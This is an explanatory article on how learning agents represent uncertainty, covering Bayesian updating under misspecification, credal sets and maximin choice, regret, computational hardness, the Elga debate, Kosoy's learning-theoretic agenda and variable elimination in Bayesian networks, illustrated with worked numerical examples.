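# Representing uncertainty in learning agents, and the distance from theory to efficient algorithms

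## How an agent's uncertainty is modelled and what learning costs

A learning agent is a system that acts in an environment it does not fully know and uses what it observes to act better later. Examples are a robot finding its way through an unfamiliar building and a program that learns by trial which of several treatments to recommend. The agent needs a way to represent what it does not know, and rules for revising that representation and basing decisions on it. In the standard model, the agent assigns probabilities to possible descriptions of its environment and updates them as evidence comes in. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed other models, including some that use sets of probabilities instead of single ones and some that assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In their general form, most of these models, including the standard one, require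 more computation than any machine can supply. The algorithms people run are restricted or approximate versions of them.

### The agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning from reward. It describes the agent's situation as a loop. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, and a number called the reward measures how good the result was. Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, uses the example of a bird with three levers. When the bird steps on a lever, either seeds come out or nothing happens, and the bird cannot see the mechanism.

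A policy is a rule that takes the history, meaning every past action and observation, and returns the next action. An environment takes the history and the latest action and returns a probability for each possible observation. These probabilities can depend on past actions. For example, one of Gelb's levers releases seeds half the time if the bird used it last, and always otherwise. If each lever's chance of releasing seeds is fixed regardless of the history, the problem is a bandit, named after the casino's "one-armed bandit".

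The agent does not know which environment it faces. It starts with a hypothesis class, which is the set of environment descriptions it can consider, and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight before the agent sees any evidence.

### Bayes' rule and a coin with two hypotheses

Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the weights after the evidence. For a hypothesis $h$ and evidence $e$,

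$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h)\,P(e \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(e \mid h')}.$$

The factor $P(e \mid h)$, the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence under $h$. The denominator sums the same product over every hypothesis in the class, so that the new weights sum to one. This sum is trivial to compute for two hypotheses, but for astronomically many, computing it can be the only hard part of the update.

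Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.5 or 0.8, and the agent gives each possibility a prior weight of one half. The agent then sees two heads. The likelihood of this is 0.25 if the probability of heads is 0.5 and 0.64 if it is 0.8, so the posterior weight on 0.8 is 0.64 / (0.25 + 0.64), or about 0.72. Equivalently, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4.

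To forecast the next toss, the agent averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior weights. This average, called the posterior predictive, is 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.8, or about 0.72. It matches the second hypothesis's posterior weight only by coincidence. Before any tosses, the forecast was 0.65.

To act on the forecast, the standard agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. After the two heads, a bet that wins one point on heads and loses one on tails has an expected utility of about 0.43 points, so the agent takes it. Over a long interaction, the utility is the total reward, and the policy with the highest expected total under the prior is the Bayes-optimal policy. Such a policy may try a lever that looks poor now, because what the agent learns can increase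 its reward later.

### When the truth is not in the class

Everything so far assumed realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class. If the prior also gives that environment some weight, the agent's forecasts come to match the truth as long as it keeps to its policy. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) attributes this to a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, and adds that the agent may stay wrong about what would have happened under a different policy. For example, a bird that never touches the third lever may never learn anything about it.

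Now let the coin's true chance of heads be 0.65, with the same two hypotheses. In plain distance they are equally wrong, 0.15 on either side. Bayes' rule does not treat them equally, because what moves the posterior is relative entropy (also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a true chance $q$ and a hypothesis $p$ it is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

which measures how much worse, per toss and on a logarithmic scale, $p$ predicts than the truth would. From 0.65 the relative entropy is about 0.046 to the hypothesis 0.5 and 0.061 to the hypothesis 0.8. The tails are responsible: they turn up 35 percent of the time, and a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads makes them rare.

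The difference of 0.015 per toss is small, but it accumulates. A run of 1,000 tosses with exactly 650 heads leaves odds of about four million to one in favour of 0.5. Any run with more than about 66.1 percent heads favours 0.8 instead, which happens in roughly one run in four at 1,000 tosses and one in a hundred at 10,000. As the tosses continue, the posterior probability of 0.5 tends to 1, so the evidence worsens the agent's forecast, moving it from 0.65, which was exactly right, towards 0.5.

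Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version of this. If the data are independent draws from one distribution outside the model, the posterior concentrates near the distribution in the model with the smallest relative entropy from the true one, under conditions on the prior and the model's complexity. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data usually does not remove the effect of a wrong model, although it does reduce the influence of a badly chosen prior. One common repair in Jewson's review is to raise the likelihood to a power below one, so that each observation counts for less. This guards against overconfidence, but in the coin example it would only slow the movement towards 0.5.

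Without independent draws, the forecasts may never settle. Gelb describes an agent that believes it is watching a coin of fixed but unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at the start. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each block twice as long as the last. At the end of each long block, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side it has just been seeing, which will not appear at all in the next block. It corrects itself slowly, and because the blocks keep getting longer, it stays wrong for longer each time.

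### Credal sets and the worst case

Sometimes an agent has no grounds to assign a single probability, a condition known as Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. It can then hold a set of probability distributions, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, use the term for a nonempty set of distributions that is closed, meaning it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning it includes every mixture of any two of its members.

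Take a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, ends included. The bet that wins a point on heads and loses one on tails has an expected value anywhere from −0.2 to +0.2. The lower expectation is the smallest of these values, −0.2. In symbols, for a credal set $K$ and a payoff $f$,

$$\underline{E}_K[f] = \min_{P \in K} E_P[f].$$

A maximin agent chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. Betting on tails at the same stakes also has a lower expectation of −0.2, and declining both bets gives zero for certain, so the agent declines. If the prize for heads rises to two points, the lower expectation of that bet becomes 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, and the agent bets on heads.

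An agent with a prior spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 behaves differently. Its forecast averages to 0.5, so it is indifferent between the two original bets and declining. A credal set also doesn't have to describe a coin with one fixed bias. In Kosoy and Pathak's setting, an adversary may choose a new distribution from the set every round, so there may be no single bias in the range for the agent to find. Updating a credal set on evidence is harder than updating one distribution by Bayes' rule, although the simplest proposal applies that rule to every distribution in the set.

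### Regret as a measure of learning

An agent that begins in ignorance will make mistakes, so a fair test compares it with a stated standard and counts the loss. Kosoy and Pathak write the regret over $T$ rounds as

$$R_T = T\,V^* - E\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $V^*$ is the best value per round available to someone who knows the true hypothesis. In an ordinary bandit, $V^*$ is the expected reward of the best lever. With credal sets it is the highest lower expectation, the standard that Kosoy introduced in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. An agent can beat this second standard, and have negative regret, if the environment turns out kinder than the worst case.

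Suppose one lever gives a point with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.5. A bird that always uses the worse lever loses an average of 0.3 points a round compared with always using the better one, and a bird that picks at random loses 0.15. In both cases regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$, because the bird's behaviour never improves. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per round, $R_T/T$, shrinks towards zero. If regret is $\sqrt{T}$, the average is 0.1 a round after 100 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

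Sublinear regret counts as learning only if it holds for every hypothesis in the class. A bird that always steps on the first lever has no regret if that lever is best, but a bird has to use what it sees to do well whichever lever is best.

For some classes of environments, no agent can achieve low regret in every member. Gelb uses an environment from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in which going left on the first move leads to heaven for ever and going right leads to hell for ever, and pairs it with its mirror image. The first move is irreversible, and the agent must make it without any evidence of which environment it is in, so no policy has low regret in both. Theorems about learning therefore tend to exclude such traps or assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

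An algorithm can also have low regret and occasionally perform very badly, as long as its average performance is good. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys a stricter guarantee, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which the algorithm outputs a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after a stated number of episodes, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

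### Data and computing time

A learner needs data and computing time, and the two requirements can be very different. It is statistically efficient if it can learn from a reasonable amount of data, however long the computation takes. For bandits, Kosoy and Pathak take this to mean sublinear regret under every hypothesis in the class. The data requirement is often well understood. Steier reports that in an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the permitted error quadruples the data needed.

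An algorithm is usually considered efficient in computing time if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. For a problem of size 100, $n^3$ is a million steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. An algorithm that needs $2^n$ steps would take the same machine about 40 trillion years.

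Many problems are like a jigsaw puzzle, in that finding the solution may take a painstaking search but anyone can check a finished one at a glance (*Computational Complexity*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). NP is the class of problems whose solutions a polynomial-time algorithm can check. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a given logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the conjecture that none exists as often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

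The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of counting problems, such as finding how many settings of the variables make a formula true. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a count above zero means that one does, and it can be hard even where finding a solution is easy. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in this class. Computing a probability can require counting. If a fair coin decides each variable, the probability that the formula is true is the number of solutions divided by the number of settings. Both kinds of hardness concern the worst case, so even if the conjectures hold and no fast method works for every instance, restricted families of instances may still have fast methods.

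Kosoy and Pathak define a learner as computationally efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in $T$, and its regret is at most a polynomial in the size times $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. Requiring only sublinear regret would be too weak, because it would allow Pitt's delaying trick, in which a learner that needs an exponentially long calculation idles until enough rounds have passed that the calculation is short in comparison. Its regret would eventually be sublinear, but on a problem of size 100 that might take $2^{100}$ rounds.

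### Planning and learning

Planning means finding the best action or policy when the hypothesis is known, while learning means finding out from experience which hypothesis holds. Planning alone can take a lot of computation. With three levers and two possible observations, a bird has about 3.7 quadrillion possible histories of 20 steps, and in general a policy has to cover all of them. In a bandit with known chances, the bird can ignore its history and use the best lever every time. Much of the work on efficient algorithms consists of finding structure that allows shortcuts like this.

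Structure that reduces the amount of data an agent needs does not always reduce its computation time. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) studied Markov decision processes, environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They assumed that the value of each state and action under the best policy is a linear function of a few known features. Earlier work had shown that, under this assumption, the number of samples needed to learn a good policy is polynomial in the number of features, however many states there are. Kane and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a good policy unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

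The proof encodes a satisfiability problem as an environment. Each state assigns a value to every variable, and the agent sees one clause that the assignment fails to satisfy. Its three actions each flip one variable in that clause. Any solution satisfies the clause, so at least one of the flips brings the agent closer to the solution, where it receives a large reward. An algorithm that could collect the reward quickly would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly. The algorithm can query the rewards and transitions of any state in constant time, so the difficulty lies in computing a policy rather than in a lack of data.

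A follow-up, *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* by Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), raised the lower bound to exponential time under a stronger assumption about satisfiability. It also contrasts this result with linear regression, the corresponding problem of fitting a line to labelled data, which needs little data and little computing time. Similar gaps occur outside the study of agents. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes many estimation problems in which the data contain enough information but no known polynomial-time algorithm can make the best use of it.

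Learning can also be easy even when using what was learned is hard. A comment under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example with two hypotheses about a machine that labels networks with numbers. The label is either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another or the size of the largest group with no two joined. Both quantities are NP-hard to compute. Yet a learner that may choose its own test can submit a network of $n$ points with every pair joined. The label will be $n$ under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so this one test identifies the correct hypothesis. Predicting the label of the next network remains as hard as before. According to a reply in the same discussion, the example is valid, but outside contrived cases a class that is feasible to learn seldom contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate.

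## Why study uncertainty separately from the algorithms that handle it

Once the learner in the last example has made its test, it lacks only the computing time to work out what its hypothesis implies, so more data will not help it. An agent can be uncertain in several ways that call for different behaviour, and the case for studying uncertainty on its own starts from this fact.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

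The most familiar kind of uncertainty is chance. An agent that knows a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss with better than 50% accuracy, no matter how many tosses it observes or how long it computes. It can only weigh the possible outcomes by their probabilities when choosing what to do.

An agent that does not know a coin's bias does not know which model of the coin is right. Experimenting is useful in this case because the agent learns something about the next toss from each one.

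An agent can also be unsure what its own beliefs imply. The definition of π determines whether its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit is even, but nobody knows the answer. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this doubt, because it requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it is already certain of. The useful response is to calculate, and to bet sensibly in the meantime. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call this logical uncertainty and list it as a research problem separate from realistic world-models and decision theory.

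Finally, the environment may be too complex to model. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems agents face when they are part of the world they act on, points out that such an agent's models must fit inside the environment they describe. Other agents make this harder. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, she never finishes. When the environment is too complex to model, the truth lies outside the agent's hypothesis class, and Bayes' rule can leave the agent confidently wrong, as it did with the coin whose true chance of heads was 0.65. A sensible agent would look for a policy that does acceptably well whatever its models leave out.

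Any of the four can produce a forecast of 0.5, so an agent cannot tell from the forecast alone whether to gamble, experiment, calculate or take precautions. The first two are easy to confuse. If an agent starts out treating every bias of a coin as equally likely, one head moves its forecast from 0.5 to 0.67. After 500 heads and 500 tails the forecast is again 0.5, but one more head moves it only to 0.5005. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes a similar case, in which an agent gains evidence about an oddly shaped object but the agent's probability stays the same. The paper calls this a reduction in ambiguity.

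A Bayesian agent that keeps its whole posterior can distinguish randomness in the rewards from its own lack of data, but many algorithms discard this information. Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, stores one running estimate of future reward for each action in each state. An estimate of 0.5 may reflect thousands of pulls of a lever that gives a reward of 1 half the time, or it may be the initial value the programmer chose. The programmer therefore has to add a separate rule for exploring, such as acting at random one time in ten. Someone who starts with the algorithm can easily miss that it merges two kinds of uncertainty, because it runs without distinguishing them.

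### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices in which people do seem to act on the distinction. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. First, you choose between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. Most people choose red. Then you choose between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow and one that pays $100 if it is black or yellow. Most people choose black or yellow.

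No single probability distribution fits both choices. Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring red to black requires $r > b$. The second preference requires $b + y > r + y$, which reduces to $b > r$. Attitudes to money cannot explain the conflict, because every bet has the same prize and only the chance of winning it differs.

A credal set removes the conflict. It contains every distribution with $r = 1/3$, $b$ anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and $y = 2/3 - b$.

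| Bet | Probability of winning | Lower probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |

A maximin agent compares the lower probabilities and makes the usual choices. Unlike ordinary probabilities, these do not add up. Black and yellow each have a lower probability of 0, but together they have 2/3, because the agent knows how many balls are not red but not how many of those are black or yellow.

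The fact that people choose this way does not prove that it is rational. A Bayesian who considers all 61 possible divisions equally likely gives black a probability of 1/3 and is indifferent between the bets in each pair. The Bayesian can also point out that not knowing the proportion need not lower your chance of winning. If you are allowed to bet on yellow as well, you can flip a fair coin to choose between black and yellow. Your chance of winning is then $\tfrac12 b + \tfrac12(\tfrac23 - b) = \tfrac13$, the same as for red, provided that the contents of the urn do not depend on your flip.

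### Dalrymple's general definition of belief

Credal sets are one of several alternatives to a single distribution. In July 2026, the researcher David Dalrymple published a short post, *Imprecise beliefs: A tiny introduction*, with a definition meant to cover all of them. It defines a belief as a function that assigns each probability distribution a score, from zero to infinity, for how inconsistent it is with what the agent believes. The function must be lower semicontinuous, meaning that a distribution's score cannot jump above the scores of distributions approaching it.

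For Ellsberg's urn, the belief gives a score of zero to every distribution with one third red and infinity to all others. A Bayesian prior $p$ gives each distribution $\mu$ a score equal to its relative entropy, $D(\mu \,\|\, p)$. An observation $E$ gives zero to the distributions in which $E$ is certain and infinity to the rest. To combine beliefs, the agent adds the scores. For any $\mu$ in which $E$ is certain, adding the prior and the observation gives

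$$D(\mu \,\|\, p) + 0 = D\big(\mu \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid E)\big) + \ln\frac{1}{p(E)}.$$

The first term on the right is the belief of an agent whose distribution is the ordinary posterior, so addition reproduces Bayes' rule. The second term is a constant that Bayes' rule discards when it rescales the weights to sum to one. In the earlier example of a coin with a 0.5 or 0.8 chance of heads, two heads had a probability of 0.445, which makes the constant 0.81. Dalrymple interprets the constant as the misfit between the data and the whole model, and connects its loss with the philosopher Deborah Mayo's criticism of Bayesian reasoning. But the constant means little without something to compare it with. For example, a hundred tosses of a coin known to be fair give a constant of 69 whichever way they fall.

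Dalrymple motivates the definition with a puzzle. A coin is biased by more than five percentage points, but you don't know in which direction. You can bet on heads, on tails, or on a fair twenty-sided die showing at least 12, which has a probability of 0.45. Any single distribution for the coin gives either heads or tails a probability of at least 0.5, so the die is never the best bet. Dalrymple thinks betting on the die can still be rational, for instance if a near-perfect predictor called Omega has rigged the coin against you.

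Several commenters replied that a Bayesian can believe that the coin will land opposite to the bet. Betting on either side then has no chance of winning, so the die is the best choice. Dalrymple answered that this belief is no longer a probability distribution over the coin's outcome. That is true, but learning agents normally use this kind of hypothesis. In reinforcement learning, an environment takes the agent's action as an input. The puzzle is therefore an argument against assigning one probability to heads regardless of the bet, but not against standard Bayesian agents.

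Oliver Richardson raised a more practical difficulty. People already find it hard to specify one distribution over many variables, Richardson wrote, and choosing a score for every possible distribution is far harder. Dalrymple replied that the definition specifies what a belief means without prescribing how to write it down. Dalrymple also called probabilistic dependency graphs, which Richardson had developed with the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, the best notation published so far. These diagrams combine local probability statements, even conflicting ones, with a degree of confidence in each. Neither the definition nor Dalrymple's reply establishes how much computation it takes to find the distribution with the lowest score.

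### The argument for sharp probabilities

Many philosophers reject imprecise beliefs. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational agent would have an exact probability even when a range seems more honest, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on a range. In his example, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems unjustified, and one might prefer to give a range such as 10 to 80 percent.

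Suppose an agent is offered two bets on any claim $H$, one right after the other. On bet A, it loses $10 if $H$ is true and wins $15 if $H$ is false. On bet B, it wins $15 if $H$ is true and loses $10 if $H$ is false. The agent cares only about money, knows that both offers are coming and learns nothing about $H$ between them. Accepting both guarantees a $5 gain, so rejecting both is foolish.

If an agent assigns $H$ a single probability $p$, bet A has an expected value of $15 - 25p$ dollars and bet B has an expected value of $25p - 10$ dollars. A is positive when $p$ is below 0.6 and B is positive when $p$ is above 0.4, so the agent always has reason to accept at least one. An agent with the range 0.1 to 0.8 that applies maximin to each bet separately rejects both, because their lowest expected values are −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B.

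Elga then rejects several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could bet as if its probability were the midpoint of the range, 0.45. It would then value a $100 ticket on $H$ at $45, but evidence too vague to determine a probability should also be too vague to determine a price. In a later list of corrections, Elga accepted an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss in which the midpoint rule leads to betting that matches no agent with sharp probabilities. Alternatively, rejecting bet A could narrow the agent's range so that it accepts bet B. But then putting on a raincoat could make an agent more confident of rain without any new evidence about the weather. Elga also rejects rules about plans or sequences of actions. They forbid an agent that has turned down bet A to turn down bet B, yet allow another agent with the same beliefs to turn down bet B if it was never offered bet A, although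 both agents have the same money at stake in bet B.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also finds that Elga has not established his case. For the two bets, a maximin agent can avoid the bad result by reasoning backwards and counting the bets it already holds. If it has accepted bet A, adding bet B replaces a lower expectation of −$5 with a certain gain of $5, so it will accept. If it has rejected bet A, it will also reject bet B and end with nothing. Knowing this, it accepts bet A. It does not have to commit to a plan in advance, and it never reaches the situation that causes problems for rules about plans. This answer does not work for every sequence of decisions,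 because evidence that arrives between choices can change the worst case, and the agent may then no longer want to follow the policy it preferred at the start.

Elga's thesis also has a narrower scope than its title suggests. It concerns a perfectly rational agent with all the computers and brain upgrades it could want, which no one can build. In a footnote, Elga allows that maximin theories may describe how a non-ideal agent should act, and accepts that the argument is not an objection to them on that reading.

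A defender of credal sets still has to explain how wide they should be. An agent whose set contains every smooth prior over a coin's bias never learns anything useful, because even after 1,000 heads in a row, some member of the set still gives the next head a probability below 0.01. Clifton argues in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that the real question is how wide the set should be, since almost nobody would defend a forecast of rain to eight decimal places. The statistician Ryan Martin goes further in *Statistics, imprecise probabilities, and possibilistic inferential models* (2026), arguing that probability-like conclusions from data must be imprecise to be reliable.

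Whether beliefs should be precise matters to people who try to judge the distant effects of their actions. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* warns that if beliefs should be severely imprecise, we may have no idea whether our choices make the long-term future better or worse. A July 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses Elga's conclusion to dismiss that worry.

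### Kosoy's case for starting with theory

Vanessa Kosoy argues for developing the theory before building a working algorithm. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes her programme to develop a general mathematical theory of agents and use it to align AI systems with human values. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that treats every computer program as a possible description of its environment. No computer can run AIXI. The programme involves identifying the model's faults and repairing them one at a time.

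Kosoy compares the benefit of a theory to that of cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure reduces the question of security to a list of assumptions that people can check, though it does not stop someone from using a birthday as a password. Without a theory, a designer has a chain of plausible steps, any of which may hide an assumption. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she told Petillo that experiments alone cannot make up for the lack of a theory, because a trend measured on existing systems may break at a transition that the measurements do not reveal. She added that theorists need not wait for data, since algorithms are mathematical objects.

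Kosoy leaves efficiency until later because the two obvious shortcuts fail. One is to limit how long the ideal agent's programs may run, but the resulting agent typically still needs far too much computation. The other is to start with something efficient. Polynomial-time methods exist for Markov decision processes with few states, but they assume that the agent can undo its mistakes, usually have no preference for simpler hypotheses, and use hypotheses too crude for the real world. If some actions are irreversible, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard with only a few deterministic hypotheses. Kosoy wants a prior that is rich but can be learned with little computation, and is looking for a "frugal" language in which to write its hypotheses.

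Theory can also rule out a goal before anyone spends time on it. For example, no agent can quickly learn every environment that has a simple description, even if it can always start again. Kosoy gives the example of a terminal that gives a reward for the correct 30-digit binary password and resets after a wrong one. The environment takes little more than 30 bits to describe, but an agent needs about 537 million attempts on average. No algorithm can lower that average, so the theorist has to ask for a weaker guarantee or assume more about the environment.

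Limited computation also creates its own kind of uncertainty. An agent can only use hypotheses whose consequences it has the resources to compute, and it has no reason to expect the real world to be among them. Kosoy concludes that a theory of realistic agents needs guarantees that hold without realizability. Such guarantees are well developed for prediction and classification, but she describes them as much less understood for reinforcement learning.

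How close does the theory have to come to the program that finally runs? Kosoy answered this in a comment on *Modeling versus Implementation*, an essay by the researcher Cole Wyeth. She described a spectrum with four positions:

- Researchers prove theorems about the exact algorithm they run, and may even verify the code formally.
- They prove or conjecture theorems about an algorithm that is feasible in principle but impractical. The real program is close to it, and they have good arguments that the differences do no harm.
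- The real program resembles the ideal one only as deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate rewards, resembles plain Q-learning. Heuristics do much of the work.
- The ideal is something like AIXI, which nobody could run and which has little direct resemblance to the real program, but there is some reason to expect the two to share certain properties.

She then added that a single line is too simple, because the strength of the evidence for the theorems and the plausibility of their assumptions also matter. For safety, she wants to be as near the first position as possible. A program can stay near it while using a heuristic that nobody understands, for example if the heuristic must supply a checkable certificate with each suggestion. Researchers might also prove that, whatever the heuristic suggests, the whole system never does worse than a simple fixed policy, such as doing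 nothing. Someone replied that anything better than the last two positions was unrealistic.

Another commenter pointed out that a theory of this kind can focus on what an agent should achieve rather than how it works internally. A regret bound is one such requirement, and any algorithm that meets it is acceptable, just as any sorting method is acceptable if it puts the list in order.

### Learning systems built without the theory

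The history of machine learning is the best argument against studying uncertainty before looking for algorithms. *Deep learning as program synthesis* recalls that Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI rests, remained a theoretical ideal because even its approximations were exponentially slow, so practical researchers moved on. Neural networks then mastered Go, largely solved protein structure prediction, and learned to write code and solve competition mathematics, although their designers had not first settled what kind of uncertainty a network represents. Wyeth wishes the theorists well but suspects they will find it rather hard to invent a paradigm that overtakes deep learning.

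Kosoy grants that deep learning works and that trial and error produced much of it. But theorems show that learning from arbitrary data can be intractable even when a network can express the exact answer. Networks still learn text, sound and images, so real-world data probably share some property that makes them learnable, and nobody has fully described that property mathematically. Kosoy guesses that it has to do with how the world divides into parts and scales. If she is right, the success of neural networks is something for a theory of learning to explain.

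That does not tell an engineer what to do differently. Petillo put the engineer's view to Kosoy as "If it ain't broke, don't fix it." Kosoy replied that developers adjust a system until each visible problem disappears, which works until they notice a problem too late or do not know how to fix it. Her example from existing systems was the jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a chatbot's restrictions. Jailbreaks show that patches can fail, but not that a theory of agents would have prevented them.

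A different objection is that an ideal agent with unlimited computing power may be a poor guide to agents without it. The ideal agent is never uncertain about the consequences of its beliefs and never has to decide what is worth thinking about, so approximating it more closely may teach a designer nothing about either problem. Pitt's delaying trick shows that even a definition of learning can go wrong in this way. Wyeth defends abstract models for the limited purpose of showing why a safety plan would fail. To conclude that a plan will work, a designer would also need to know that the model remains accurate as the agent becomes far more intelligent.

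Kosoy agrees that the theory should include computing limits, which are the first problem on her agenda's list. Her *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* describes work on how learners could exploit the world's division into parts to exponentially reduce both the data and the computing time they need. The research has not yet achieved this aim, and in 2023 she wrote that most of the agenda's work still lay ahead.

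According to a commenter on Wyeth's essay, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set aside their long-running work on the foundations of agency largely because systems based on language models were advancing faster than the researchers' understanding. Kosoy told Petillo that she expected several decades to pass before AI could threaten human survival, and that time gained through regulation would be of little use unless researchers used it to develop a theory. If the threat comes much sooner than she expects, the theory may not be ready in time to guide the design of those systems.

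## Bayesian networks and the cost of inference

Many quantities depend directly on only a few others, and researchers have known how to exploit this since the 1980s. A Bayesian network records these dependencies so that a large probability distribution can be written compactly. It keeps the standard model of uncertainty, and there is a fairly precise theory of which structure makes the calculations efficient.

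### Storing a distribution over many variables

Suppose an agent has beliefs about 30 yes-or-no questions. A full table gives a probability for each of the $2^{30}$ combinations of answers. The probabilities sum to one, so the last follows from the others, and the agent has to store 1,073,741,823 numbers.

A Bayesian network replaces this table with a graph and many small tables. The graph has a node for each variable. Arrows lead to a variable from its parents, the variables on which it directly depends, and never form a cycle. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete combination:

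$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs eight numbers. If no variable has more than three parents, 30 variables need at most 240.

The saving depends on conditional independence. Two variables $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ if, once an agent knows $Z$, learning $Y$ does not change the probability it assigns to $X$. Given its parents, each variable in a Bayesian network is conditionally independent of every other variable except its descendants.

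Here is a network with four variables. A storm can cause a blackout or flood a railway line, and either can lead the railway to cancel a train.

| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Storm ($S$) | none | 0.2 |
| Blackout ($B$) | $S$ | 0.5 with a storm, 0.1 without |
| Flood ($F$) | $S$ | 0.4 with a storm, 0.1 without |
| Cancellation ($C$) | $B$, $F$ | 0.9 with both, 0.8 with only a blackout, 0.5 with only a flood, 0.1 with neither |

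The network needs nine numbers, while the full table needs 15. Someone who knows whether there was a storm learns nothing about the blackout from hearing of a flood. But if they also know that the train was cancelled, news of a flood becomes relevant. On a day with no storm, it lowers the probability of a blackout from 0.39 to 0.17, because the flood already explains the cancellation.

### Variable elimination by hand

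Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others. Suppose the railway has cancelled the train, and you want the probability of a storm. Bayes' rule requires a sum over the other unobserved variables, the blackout and the flood. Variable elimination does this sum one variable at a time. *Bayesian dynamic scheduling of multipurpose batch processes under incomplete look-ahead information* (2025) applies the method to factory schedules and describes it as three repeated steps: select a variable, multiply all the tables that contain it, and sum the product over its values.

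In this example, the order of the sums is

$$P(S, C{=}\text{yes}) = P(S)\sum_B P(B \mid S)\sum_F P(F \mid S)\,P(C{=}\text{yes} \mid B, F).$$

We eliminate the flood first. If there was a storm and a blackout, the probability of a cancellation is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84. The same calculation gives 0.26 for a storm without a blackout, 0.81 for a blackout without a storm, and 0.14 for neither. These four numbers form a new table over $S$ and $B$.

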